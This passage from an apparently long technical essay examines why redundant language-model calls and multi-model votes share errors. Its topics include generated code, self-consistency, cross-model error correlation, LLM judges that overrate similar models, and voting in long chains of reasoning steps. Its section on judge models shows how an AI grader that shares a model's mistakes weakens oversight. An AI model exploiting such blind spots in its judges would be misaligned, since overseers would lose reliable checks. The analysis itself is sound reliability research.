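The benefit also depended on which models were combined. The pair whose failures overlapped least, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, captured 0.59 of the possible gain with three versions and 0.69 with five. With two weaker models, Ministral 3 and the smallest Qwen coding model, five versions were worse than one on average. Even the most reliable pair, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS, reached only 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. A developer who can identify the best model may therefore do better using it alone. Similarly, the Codex versions of the launch program would have gained nothing from being combined with other versions.

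Similarity between the programs' text was a poor predictor of whether they failed the same tests. C++ solutions by different models were less alike than those by the same model, averaging 0.55 rather than 0.76 on a standard scale of program similarity, but they still failed many of the same tests.

Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 partly correct programs by hand. On a problem about whether equal values in a grid are connected, 34 such programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of them relied on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignored where the values lay. This one kind of fault caused failures on different inputs, as the cosine mistake had in 1986, so a low overlap in failures does not prove that the programmers, human or not, reasoned differently. On another problem, 254 programs ran out of time because they repeated a step many times where a single formula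 would have worked. Four models wrote 209 of them, and the strongest models wrote none.

The study's numbers may not apply to newer or larger models. Most of its twelve models date from 2024 and 2025, some are small, and none was among the largest available. The stronger models also had failures more distinct from those of other models, so failures of newer models may be less dependent on one another. But the launch experiment used more recent models and still found one fault in 18 programs.

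The baseline is also strict, because it treats all the tests within a category as equally hard. Tests differ in difficulty, which is enough to make separately written programs fail together, so a score of 2.04 does not by itself show that the models share weaknesses beyond those any programmer would have. This objection does not apply to the comparison between one model and several, because both kinds of group faced the same tests. The cause of the shortfall hardly matters to an engineer who wants to know how well voting will work.

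### When the most common program is wrong

Developers often generate many programs from one model, group those that behave alike and choose the largest group. This is plurality voting, which does not require a majority. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where it picks the wrong program. The task is to replace question marks in a string with letters so that the letters of a second string appear within it in order, though not necessarily adjacent. GPT-4o wrote a correct program 7% of the time. The most common wrong program, which failed to move on to the next letter of the second string, appeared 23% of the time. Sampling more programs therefore makes plurality voting more likely to choose the wrong one.

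The problem is worse for tasks with several correct answers. For the input "??" and the target "a", both "aa" and "ab" are right. Correct programs may therefore give different outputs while the faulty ones all give the same output.

The usual remedies rely on the same model to check its own work. Dai and colleagues had GPT-4o write a formal condition that every correct output should satisfy. In 73% of attempts, the condition accepted both the correct program and the faulty one. On another task, the problem asked for at least as many black balls as white, but the program chose equal numbers, and the checking condition contained the same error. When one model writes both a program and its acceptance test, the two can therefore have a common-mode failure.

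Dai and colleagues propose asking a different question whose answer determines the answer to the first, which applies forced diversity to the problem instead of the programmer. For the string task, this question could ask for every target that could have led to a given output. A correct program for the original task and a correct program for the reversed one must match exactly, and each wrong program for one task can match only one kind of wrong program for the other. Because the reversed task usually needs a different algorithm, the model is less likely to make the corresponding mistake.

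Researchers tested the method with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two collections of programming problems. A program that passed the cross-check was 16% more likely to be correct than one chosen by other methods, such as generated tests and formal conditions. When the tool could also decline to answer, it was 7% more reliable than the strongest alternative. It could pick out correct programs that the model produced only 7% of the time, which no vote among the samples would have found.

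The method works only to the extent that the second question leads the model to a different algorithm. Dai and colleagues choose their transformations by intuition and then test them. Some faults may survive the change. If the launch program's condition became "list every radius for which these three points fit inside the circle", a model that confuses the two circles would probably use the wrong one again, and the two wrong programs would agree.

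## Shared errors in the answers of language models

The circle fault appeared in programs written by models from several companies. Developers rely on the same kind of redundancy when they put an ordinary question to one language model several times or to several models.

Repeated calls to a language model with the same question fit Eckhardt and Lee's model better than programming teams do, because the random choices in one call don't affect another. All the dependence between the calls comes from the language model and the question.

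### Voting among samples from one model

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced voting among replicate calls, which they named self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They prompted a model to write out its reasoning before answering, sampled several lines of reasoning, and took the most common final answer. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), voting among 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

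Self-consistency takes a plurality vote among a model's samples, so it can succeed even when most samples are wrong. If 30% of samples give the right answer and the other 70% are spread evenly over seven wrong answers, the right answer wins. Winning with a minority of samples is more likely when the answer is a number than when there are four options, and impossible when the answer is yes or no. As the number of samples grows, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is right.

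Recent measurements show smaller gains, partly because single answers have improved. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) sampled eight reasoning models five times on each of 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. The table converts Ku's percentages into numbers of wrong answers. The fourth column is calculated for a majority vote in which every sample is equally likely to fail on every question.

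| Model | Wrong, first sample | Wrong, vote of five | Wrong, vote of five, if independent | Questions with five identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28 | 10 | 0.2 | 92.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30 | 21 | 0.2 | 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 14 | 0.1 | 93.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 57 | 53 | 1.6 | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 428 | 388 | about 350 | 35.3% |

Ku concludes that the stronger models' errors are deterministic, typically the same wrong answer five times out of five. That may be true of the errors that remained after voting. But voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's 28 first-sample errors, so on most of those questions other samples must have differed from the first. GPT-5's first samples were also unusually poor. In Ku's other runs on these questions, a single sample made only 12 to 15 errors, and voting gained much less compared with those runs.

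Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, reached a similar conclusion with Google's Gemini 2.5 models. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, taking 20 samples improved the smaller model's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, or one of the 250 questions tested. On a set of mathematics problems, the larger model's accuracy rose from 98% with one sample to 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15. Loo calls this a poor return on about 15 times the computation. But the error rate fell fivefold, from 2% to 0.4%, and most of that reduction came from the first two extra samples. Whether the improvement justifies the extra computation depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be.

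### The same wrong answer every time

Voting lowers accuracy on questions where the most common answer is wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often this happens with two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. A vote among 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Bahuguna fixed the hypotheses in advance and confirmed them on 151 held-out questions.

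Voting nevertheless raised overall accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. If a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time but gives one particular wrong answer more often, voting lowers its accuracy on that question to nearly zero. If it answers correctly 45% of the time and no wrong answer is as common, voting raises its accuracy to nearly 100%. Voting therefore caused many small losses and a few large gains. The share of harmed questions also overstates the damage, because it includes questions that the model almost never answered correctly even without voting.

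Agreement among a model's samples was a weak sign that the answer was right. Qwen's samples agreed at least 75% of the time on 59 questions, and the common answer was wrong on 28 of them. Llama's samples agreed that strongly on 35 questions and were wrong on 25, which is hardly better than guessing. Bahuguna also found that even when one of Qwen's samples contradicted the majority, the model typically assigned the chosen option a probability hundreds of millions of times that of any other. The written reasoning seems to determine the answer before the model names an option.

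Llama's accuracy was near chance to begin with, and neither model is large. Bahuguna also describes a 2026 study in which Zhang and colleagues tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, and the models answered about nine in ten correctly. When the researchers reworded each question without changing its meaning, 60% of all errors were on questions that the model answered consistently across the rewordings, and 77.7% of those errors were identical in every version. Nearly half of all errors (0.60 × 0.777, or 47%) were therefore the same in every version.

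Rewording a question is a form of re-expression, which Ammann and Knight proposed as a way to avoid a program's failures by altering its input slightly. It works when the program fails only on a narrow range of inputs. These errors behave more like misread requirements, which make a program fail over a wide one. Bahuguna also cites Tan and colleagues, who found that methods that detect errors by looking for inconsistency miss these repeated mistakes.

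### When two different models are both wrong

Asking a different model should help if its misconceptions differ. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024), an early study of wrong answers to multiple-choice tests, found that errors were systematically correlated across models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on a much larger scale, using answers from two public leaderboards, HuggingFace's (349 models and 12,032 questions) and Stanford's HELM (71 models and 14,042 questions).

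For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two models chose the same wrong option. Leaving out correct answers prevents accuracy from inflating the measure, since two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. On HELM, where each question has three wrong options, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they chose among those options at random. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

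Kim and colleagues then used regression to see which pairs agreed most. On HELM, two models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. Accuracy mattered more. Their coefficients imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on 60% of their joint errors, while two that are each one standard deviation more accurate agree on about 74%. Replacing a second model from the same company with an equally accurate one from elsewhere should therefore change agreement on joint errors only slightly.

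The measure covers only half of what matters to a voter. It shows whether two models that fail on the same question give the same wrong answer, but not how often they fail on the same question. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combined the two in a measure they call CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

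Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over questions and calculated from the probabilities that each model assigns to the options. Chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If they are right with probabilities a and b and every question has m options, it is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(m − 1).

The first term is the chance that both models are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree.

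The next table applies both measures to invented pairs of models, where each model answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. For simplicity, each model gives its chosen option a probability of 1.

| Invented pair | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong, same answer | Both wrong, different answers | Kim and colleagues' measure | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64 | 32 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 0.33 | 0 |
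| Often wrong together, wrong answers random | 72 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Often wrong together, wrong answers mostly the same | 72 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Seldom wrong together, wrong answers always the same | 64 | 32 | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models on two collections of multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both collections and in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects. Both research teams found, using different measures, that stronger models make more similar mistakes. But both used HuggingFace's leaderboard, so their findings are not fully independent. Their models also date from 2024 or earlier, and on the leaderboard they answered without first writing out their reasoning.

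### What could cause the agreement

Shared ancestry explains some of the agreement. Many models on the HuggingFace leaderboard are modified copies of other models, and Kim and colleagues found that models built on the same base architecture agreed on 7.6 percentage points more of their joint errors. Ancestry can also be hidden, so excluding pairs from the same developer, as Goel and colleagues did, cannot remove all of it. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

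Overlapping training data is a plausible cause, but neither team measured it directly. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply among instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further on examples of instructions and good responses. They suggest that developers use similar examples for this training.

They also compared a model built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer architecture most language models use, with transformers of similar accuracy, and concluded that a different architecture may not be enough to increase diversity. Their figures are more encouraging than this conclusion. Among instruction-tuned models, a Falcon transformer had CAPA scores of 0.17 and 0.16 with models from Meta and Mistral, while the Falcon model built on Mamba scored 0.07 and 0.06 with the same two. This is one small comparison, and the two Falcon models may also have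 differed in their training.

Hard questions could make models appear similar even without shared training. Goel and colleagues grouped questions by how many models had answered them correctly and found nearly the same similarity at every level, with a slight rise on the hardest. But this grouping doesn't identify questions with one especially tempting wrong option. If such an option attracts 75% of all wrong answers and the other two attract 12.5% each, two models that err independently would choose the same wrong option on 59% of the questions they both miss, almost exactly the average on HELM. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options alike.

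Mistakes in the answer key could also produce the trend with accuracy. Suppose the key is wrong on 3 questions in 100, and two strong models both answer those three correctly and are marked wrong. If they truly fail together on seven more questions and agree on a third of them, they appear to agree on 53% of their joint errors. Two weak models that appear to fail together on 40 questions, only one of which has a wrong key, would agree on about 35% if they also agreed on a third of their true joint errors. Both research teams took the keys as given, so their results cannot separate this cause from the others.

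The right remedy for shared errors depends on their cause. A mistake in the answer key affects only the measurement, since the models' vote would have been right. If the errors come from shared ancestry or training data, models that differ in these might avoid them. A tempting wrong option may mislead models of any design, and perhaps people too.

### Models that judge other models

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers because human grading is slow. If the judge shares the other model's mistake, it marks the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using one model's answers as the answer key for all the others. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underestimated the accuracy of better models.

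Suppose that a judge model credits answers that match its own, and that it is right on 80 of 100 questions while the graded model is right on 60. Both are right on 56 and both are wrong on 16, and they give the same wrong answer on two-thirds of those 16. The judge then credits the model with 56 + 10.7, or about 67 correct answers instead of 60. Now suppose that a better model is right on 90 questions, of which the judge gets 76 right. Both are wrong on 6 and agree on 4 of them, so the judge credits the better model with only 80 correct answers instead of 90.

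Goel and colleagues tested language models as judges of whether an answer is correct, without giving them an answer key. Nine judges graded free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which had scored 10 points higher than Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Across all judges, scores rose with the graded model's similarity to the judge, even after controlling for accuracy. The correlations after this control ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and were generally stronger for smaller judges.

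Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations don't prove that similarity causes the higher grades. Proving this would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable. Still, a judge isn't necessarily impartial just because it isn't one of the graded models.

### Votes among different models

A majority vote gives every model the same weight, so it can do worse than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 84.3% accuracy for a vote among 15 models, compared with 90.5% for the best one. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If this is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, the 87% isn't comparable with Kim and colleagues' figures, because two failing models that chose different wrong options would still score 50%.

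For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of the 15 models was right. The paper treats this as a sign that the models collectively know the answers, but it is weak evidence, because if all 15 had guessed at random among four options, at least one would have been right 98.7% of the time.

Several recent papers calculate how much correlated voters can achieve. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes among N models, each right with probability p, as

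p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N,

where ρ is the average correlation between two models' successes. For the same variance, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent voters would be enough. With ρ = 0.5, ten models count as about 1.8 independent voters, and no number of models counts as more than two.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) goes further and derives a minimum error rate for a vote among any number of models. It assumes that a bell-shaped factor common to all the models makes some questions harder. If each model is right with probability α, the minimum is

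Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is now the correlation between the models' underlying scores. For models that are right 80% of the time and have ρ = 0.5, the minimum is about 12%.

This minimum follows from the bell-shaped assumption, under which there are always some questions that more than half the models get wrong. Correlation alone does not imply such a minimum. In the earlier example with easy and hard inputs, voting among enough versions removed the failures even though the versions were not independent.

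Counting the votes differently can recover part of the loss. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, proposes giving each family of related models a single vote. Six models from one family whose successes have a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent votes, but a simple count gives them six. The method gains nothing when every family has the same number of models, because a simple count already gives the families equal weight.

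A simple majority may also be the wrong rule when wrongly approving a case and wrongly rejecting one have unequal costs. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, analysed 174,384 yes-or-no votes by 28 models and let the number of "yes" votes needed for approval vary with these costs. Choosing this threshold as if errors were independent lowered the loss from 60.25 to 52.50 on their scale. Their full method, which also modelled shared errors, reduced the loss by 15.73%, which implies a loss of about 50.8, so most of the improvement came from weighing the costs.

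### Where a different model helps

A different model can catch many of the errors that a model repeats on every call. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared consistent wrong answers 3.5 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. If each model misses 10% of questions and is consistently wrong on 60% of those, it is consistently wrong on about 6% of all questions. When one model is consistently wrong, the other would then be too about 21% of the time. Calling the first model again would seldom correct such an error, while the second model would avoid repeating it about four times in five, although it may still give a different wrong answer.

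The second model is most useful when the system can stop on a disagreement. In the invented pair of models that are often wrong together and mostly give the same wrong answers, each model is right on 80 of the 100 questions. They agree on 80 questions and are right on 72 of those, so an answer they agree on is right 90% of the time. For independent models, it would be right 98% of the time. The pair's disagreements still expose 12 of each model's 20 errors, but they leave 20 questions for a person or a third model to settle.

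Combining different models can also improve an automatic vote. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that errors in such mixed committees were weakly correlated enough for voting to work in practice, though the models' training data overlaps too much for full independence. Mixing models also helped with generated programs, more than mixing languages or prompts did.

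But accuracy can matter more than diversity. Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market in which employers used language models to rank applicants. The employers hired the best people when each used a recent model from a different company, even though these models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models.

Differences between models also help when one trains another. Goel and colleagues had a small model, already trained on a task, label examples for a larger one. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger model's average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the small model's 79.2%. The larger model gained most on tasks where the two models' mistakes had been less similar before this training.

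A checker can also bring in knowledge from outside the models. Ku trained a copy of the small DeepSeek model to score the model's reasoning, using official explanations of 209 test questions. The model then answered 77 new questions five times each. Its first answers were right on 40 questions, a vote among the five answers on 43, and the answers with the highest-scored reasoning on 49. The scorer sometimes chose an answer that only one or two of the five samples had given. The test was small, but the vote and the scorer chose from the same samples, so the additional correct answers came from the scorer.

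## Redundant calls in decomposed reasoning that share background concepts

Each of those votes settled one self-contained question. Some problems are too long for one call, so developers have a program split them into small questions and send each to a separate call that receives only the material it needs. Researchers call this factored cognition. To judge whether a clinical trial supports its conclusion, for example, one call might list the claims, other calls might each compare one claim with one table of results, and a last call might combine their findings. A person can inspect each step, and each call avoids the long context that tends to make language models less accurate.

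Splitting also creates more places for errors. If the final answer is right only when every step is right, a chain of steps can't be more reliable than its least reliable step. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) adds that the chain's chance of failing is at most the sum of the steps' error rates. If the steps err independently, the chain's success rate is the product of the steps' success rates. A hundred steps that are each right 99% of the time then all succeed 37% of the time, and a thousand almost never do. Developers therefore repeat each call and vote on the answers, which applies N-version programming to single steps.

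In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described this problem and a solution he called reliability amplification. If an AI system behaves badly with a small probability ε, a larger decision that needs ten of its answers goes wrong about ten times as often. In Christiano's solution, three copies of the system discuss the question and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the proposal with the most votes wins. The probability that two or more copies are bad is about 3ε², or 3 in 10,000 when ε is 1%. If only one is bad, the scheme helps as long as the good copies can recognise a good proposal more often than chance.

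Voting is harder when a question has many good answers. Suppose 99 answers are good and one is bad, and each copy picks one at random. If the copies that pick good answers can't agree on one, voting can't filter out the bad answer, and its probability stays at 1%. The scheme also assumes that ε is small on every input. On an input that most copies get wrong, voting makes failure more likely, as the probability models predict. Christiano treated such inputs as a separate problem, which he called security amplification.

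### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, repeated each step of a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle and chose the answer by vote. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In each call, the model received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. The model was gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering.

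The system kept calling the model on a step until one answer had k more votes than any other. Suppose that each vote is right with probability p and that all wrong votes agree, which is the worst case. Every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins has a mirror image in which the wrong answer wins, and the right answer's sequence is more likely by a factor of (p/(1 − p))ᵏ. The right answer therefore wins with probability

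pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ),

and the whole task succeeds with this probability raised to the power of the number of steps.

At one error per thousand calls, a single call per step would have no realistic chance of finishing the puzzle without an error. A lead of two votes would succeed about 35% of the time, and a lead of three about 99.9% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three (k = 3), and the system got every move right. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so by this formula much longer tasks would need few extra votes.

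The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. Meyerson and colleagues tested this by sending the same 10,000 random steps to the model twice, and no step went wrong both times. But each run would have contained only about ten errors, so the result does not rule out that a step that fails once will fail again as much as a quarter of the time. If errors were independent, it would fail again one time in a thousand.

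The full run showed some dependence between errors. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps, but this happened on many more when the system accepted overlong or badly formatted answers. The number fell when Meyerson and colleagues had the system discard such answers, a practice they call red-flagging.

Step 10,241 still took 18 votes, where most steps needed three. The votes were split among one right answer and two wrong ones, and the stopping rule implies that 8 to 10 of the 18 were wrong. The sample answers that Meyerson and colleagues print show that both wrong answers made the same illegal move, because the model mistook the bottom disk of a peg for the top one. They differed only in how they wrote down the resulting position, so the system counted them separately. This helped the right answer win, because if the system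 had compared only the moves, the right and wrong ones would have been within two votes of each other after 18 votes.

### Steps that go wrong nearly every time

One unreliable step can make the whole chain fail. If one step in the million had an error rate of 55%, voting until one answer led by three would get it right only 35% of the time, and requiring a larger lead would do worse. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which a player swaps a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones by sliding and jumping. They gave every call the solution strategy and asked for one move at a time. The table gives the share of runs without an error, usually out of 50.

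| Model | Checkers of each colour | Moves | One call per step | Vote with a lead of three | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
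| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

GPT-5.2 with voting nearly always solved the puzzle with 16 checkers of each colour but never with 15, so the length of the chain does not explain these results. Most steps had an error rate close to zero, but a few had rates above one half, for o4-mini with 12 or more checkers and for GPT-5.2 with 15. On those steps the votes converged on the same wrong answer, and extra votes did not help. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, by contrast, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step.

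The lookahead method in the last column asks for eight moves per call and also uses predictions that started from the previous position, so several calls reach the same step from different starting points. On GPT-5.2's hardest step in the 15-checker puzzle, calls that started at that step were right 50% of the time, calls that started one move earlier were right 74% of the time, and calls that started two moves earlier were right every time. When o4-mini solved the 12-checker puzzle, the method used about four times as many tokens as plain voting.

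*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) similarly found that voting removes some errors but not others. Models computed MD5, a standard digital fingerprint of a piece of data, through a long sequence of calls, with one model keeping track of the computation and others doing the arithmetic. Voting removed nearly all the arithmetic errors, but most failed runs were due to the tracking model, which skipped or repeated steps. One of its errors, a jump from 40 to 48, recurred at the same place in different runs.

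### What replicate calls share

Replicate calls share at least the wording of the question, the concept library and the model. Each has a counterpart in N-version programming, and voting won't reliably remove an error that comes from any of them.

The wording of the question plays the same role as the specification in N-version programming. In factored cognition, another call often writes the question, which usually includes results from earlier steps. If that call asks the wrong thing, or an earlier result is wrong, every replicate starts from the mistake. Wording can also mislead without being wrong. Meyerson and colleagues' prompt shows which end of a list is the top of a peg only through an example, and the wrong votes on step 10,241 came from reading one list backwards.

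The concept library resembles the reference books that Knight and Leveson's students could consult, and the flawed manual that Avizienis listed among the ways one mistake could reach two teams. The strategy that Meyerson and colleagues gave to every call is a small library with one entry. Under this strategy, the model alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move with another disk. This puts the tower on the correct peg only if the number of disks is even. With 21 disks, every call could follow the strategy correctly and every vote could be unanimous, but the tower would end on the middle peg instead of the third.

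Repeated calls to the same model are like one programmer writing the same program several times, which corrects slips but repeats misconceptions. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used language models to emulate the choices of individual voters. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84–90%. Using five runs instead of one did not detectably change the error for the worst-represented group.

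One copy of a program can mask another's failure if the two run under different conditions. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely connected machines. The second copy masked 82% of software failures because the two machines were seldom in the same state. Random sampling gives replicate calls some of this variety, but it doesn't change the question, library or training they share.

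### A vote among calls that read the same concept

A simple model shows how much a shared concept can matter. Its numbers are illustrative, not measured. Suppose that a question depends on one concept in the library, and that this concept is wrong with probability 0.01. A wrong concept misleads each call 90% of the time. A call that is not misled errs 2% of the time, independently of the others. When the concept is wrong, a call therefore errs with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.902. Overall, a call errs with probability

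0.01 × 0.902 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0288.

The next table gives the error rate of a majority vote, calculated separately for a sound and a wrong concept and then combined. The last column gives the rate predicted from the 2.9% error rate of a single call, assuming that calls err independently.

| Calls voting | Error if the concept is sound | Error if the concept is wrong | Overall error | Overall error predicted under independence |
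|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 90.2% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 97.3% | 1.1% | 0.24% |
| 5 | 0.008% | 99.2% | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| 11 | 0.000003% | 99.97% | 1.0% | 0.00002% |

Voting removes the calls' separate mistakes very effectively. But it raises the error rate on questions with a wrong concept from 90% to almost 100%, because the concept leads most of the calls to a wrong answer. The overall error rate therefore stops falling at about 1%, the probability that the concept is wrong. Wrong concepts account for less than a third of the errors with a single call, about 89% with three votes, and practically all with eleven.

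The library is one of Salako's shared influences, which can make every version in a project wrong together. Its errors also persist until someone corrects them. The 1% describes a developer's uncertainty before anyone has checked the concept. If the concept is wrong, the system will fail on nearly every question that depends on it, rather than on a scattered one in a hundred.

The result assumes that a wrong concept misleads more than half of the calls. If it misled only 40% of them, three votes would still be wrong on 37% of the affected questions and eleven votes on 27%, and the rate would keep falling slowly as votes were added. A wrong concept that the model can detect is therefore much less dangerous than a plausible one. No experiment cited here measures the proportion of calls that a wrong concept misleads in a real library, so the 90% is a guess.

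Agreement among the calls also hides the errors that remain. Suppose three calls vote on a yes-or-no question. They are unanimous 94% of the time, and 0.78% of those unanimous answers are wrong, about 300 times the rate that independence predicts. Unanimous votes produce two-thirds of all wrong results, and a developer who has a person check only the split votes would miss all of these errors.

Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, uses a similar model of nine calls to examine which votes are most worth checking. Each call normally errs 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases faulty shared evidence raises that rate. When it rises to 80%, a unanimous answer is wrong 10% of the time, and checking the closest votes first is the best policy. When it rises to 90%, a unanimous answer is wrong 24% of the time, and checking the closest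 votes first leaves an overall error rate of 9.98%, worse than the 9.41% from checking the same number of cases at random. Checking first the cases where a check should remove the most error, which here are the unanimous ones, lowers the overall error rate to 6.73%. These figures were calculated exactly from synthetic votes, not from calls to a language model, and a developer would need some answers known to be right or wrong to find out which policy applies.

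### Copies and chains

When every step must succeed, however, sharing a concept improves reliability. If a chain of 1,000 steps relies on a single concept with a 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 99% chance that the concept is sound. If each step relies on its own concept, and each concept independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 1,000 are sound is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

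Three copies of a call can check one another because one can be right when another is wrong, so anything that makes them wrong together weakens the check. A chain of calls fails if any step fails, so for a given number of errors, it fails less often when the errors occur in the same runs. If 1,000 errors all occur in one run, only that run fails, but if they are spread across 1,000 runs, all 1,000 fail.

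Positively correlated failures can make a chain of steps more likely to succeed than independent failures at the same rate. If each of two steps fails with probability ε, and the covariance between their failures is C, both succeed with probability (1 − ε)² + C, so a positive C makes success more likely. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues the opposite for long chains. It correctly shows that correlation increases the variance of the number of failed steps, but wrongly concludes that the chance of no failure must therefore fall faster than under independence. The variance is higher because failures are concentrated in fewer runs, which leaves more runs without any.

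AI agents' errors have been found to cluster in this way, though a shared concept is not the only possible cause. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in software engineering tasks an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. If those two rates described the whole process, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong in the long run. A run of 50 steps would be free of errors about 22% of the time, compared with 9% if the same number of errors fell at random. But the agents rarely corrected their first mistake, so a run with one error usually ended badly. Voting on each step can stop an error from reaching the next step, which is the main reason Meyerson and colleagues vote so often.

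Giving each chain one library throughout and comparing chains that use different libraries combines the two effects. Suppose again that the chain has 1,000 steps, and that eleven calls vote on each step. With one library, the chain fails about 1% of the time, almost always because the concept is wrong. Now suppose that three authors each write the concept, that each version is independently wrong with probability 0.01, and that eleven calls per step read each version. The system takes the majority within each group of eleven and then the majority of the three groups. It fails when at least two versions are wrong, which happens about 0.03% of the time.

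Each group needs enough calls to remove slips on its own. If only one call read each version, a single wrong version would leave the other two calls without a spare vote, and a slip by either would usually defeat the step. Over 1,000 steps this would almost certainly happen. The improvement from 1% to 0.03% also depends on the authors making independent mistakes, an assumption that failed for programmers in 1986. Suppose instead that one concept in twenty is hard, and that each author gets 20% of the hard concepts wrong and none of the others. Each author is still wrong 1% of the time on average, but the three-library system now fails about 0.5% of the time, so using three libraries halves the failure rate instead of cutting it more than 30-fold.

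### Writing the library more than once

Neither Meyerson and colleagues nor Pushkin and Abbé tested separately written libraries, since they gave all calls on a puzzle the same strategy. The case for several libraries is therefore inferred from software. The nearest equivalent in software is Kelly's use of several specifications at once, and Bishop warned that these may not describe the same program. Two libraries could likewise define a term differently, and the calls would then disagree even though none contained an error.

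Keeping authors apart also prevents them from correcting one another. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 partly because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is an important defence against mistaken requirements. Two people who write a library together may catch a wrong definition that each would have missed working alone.

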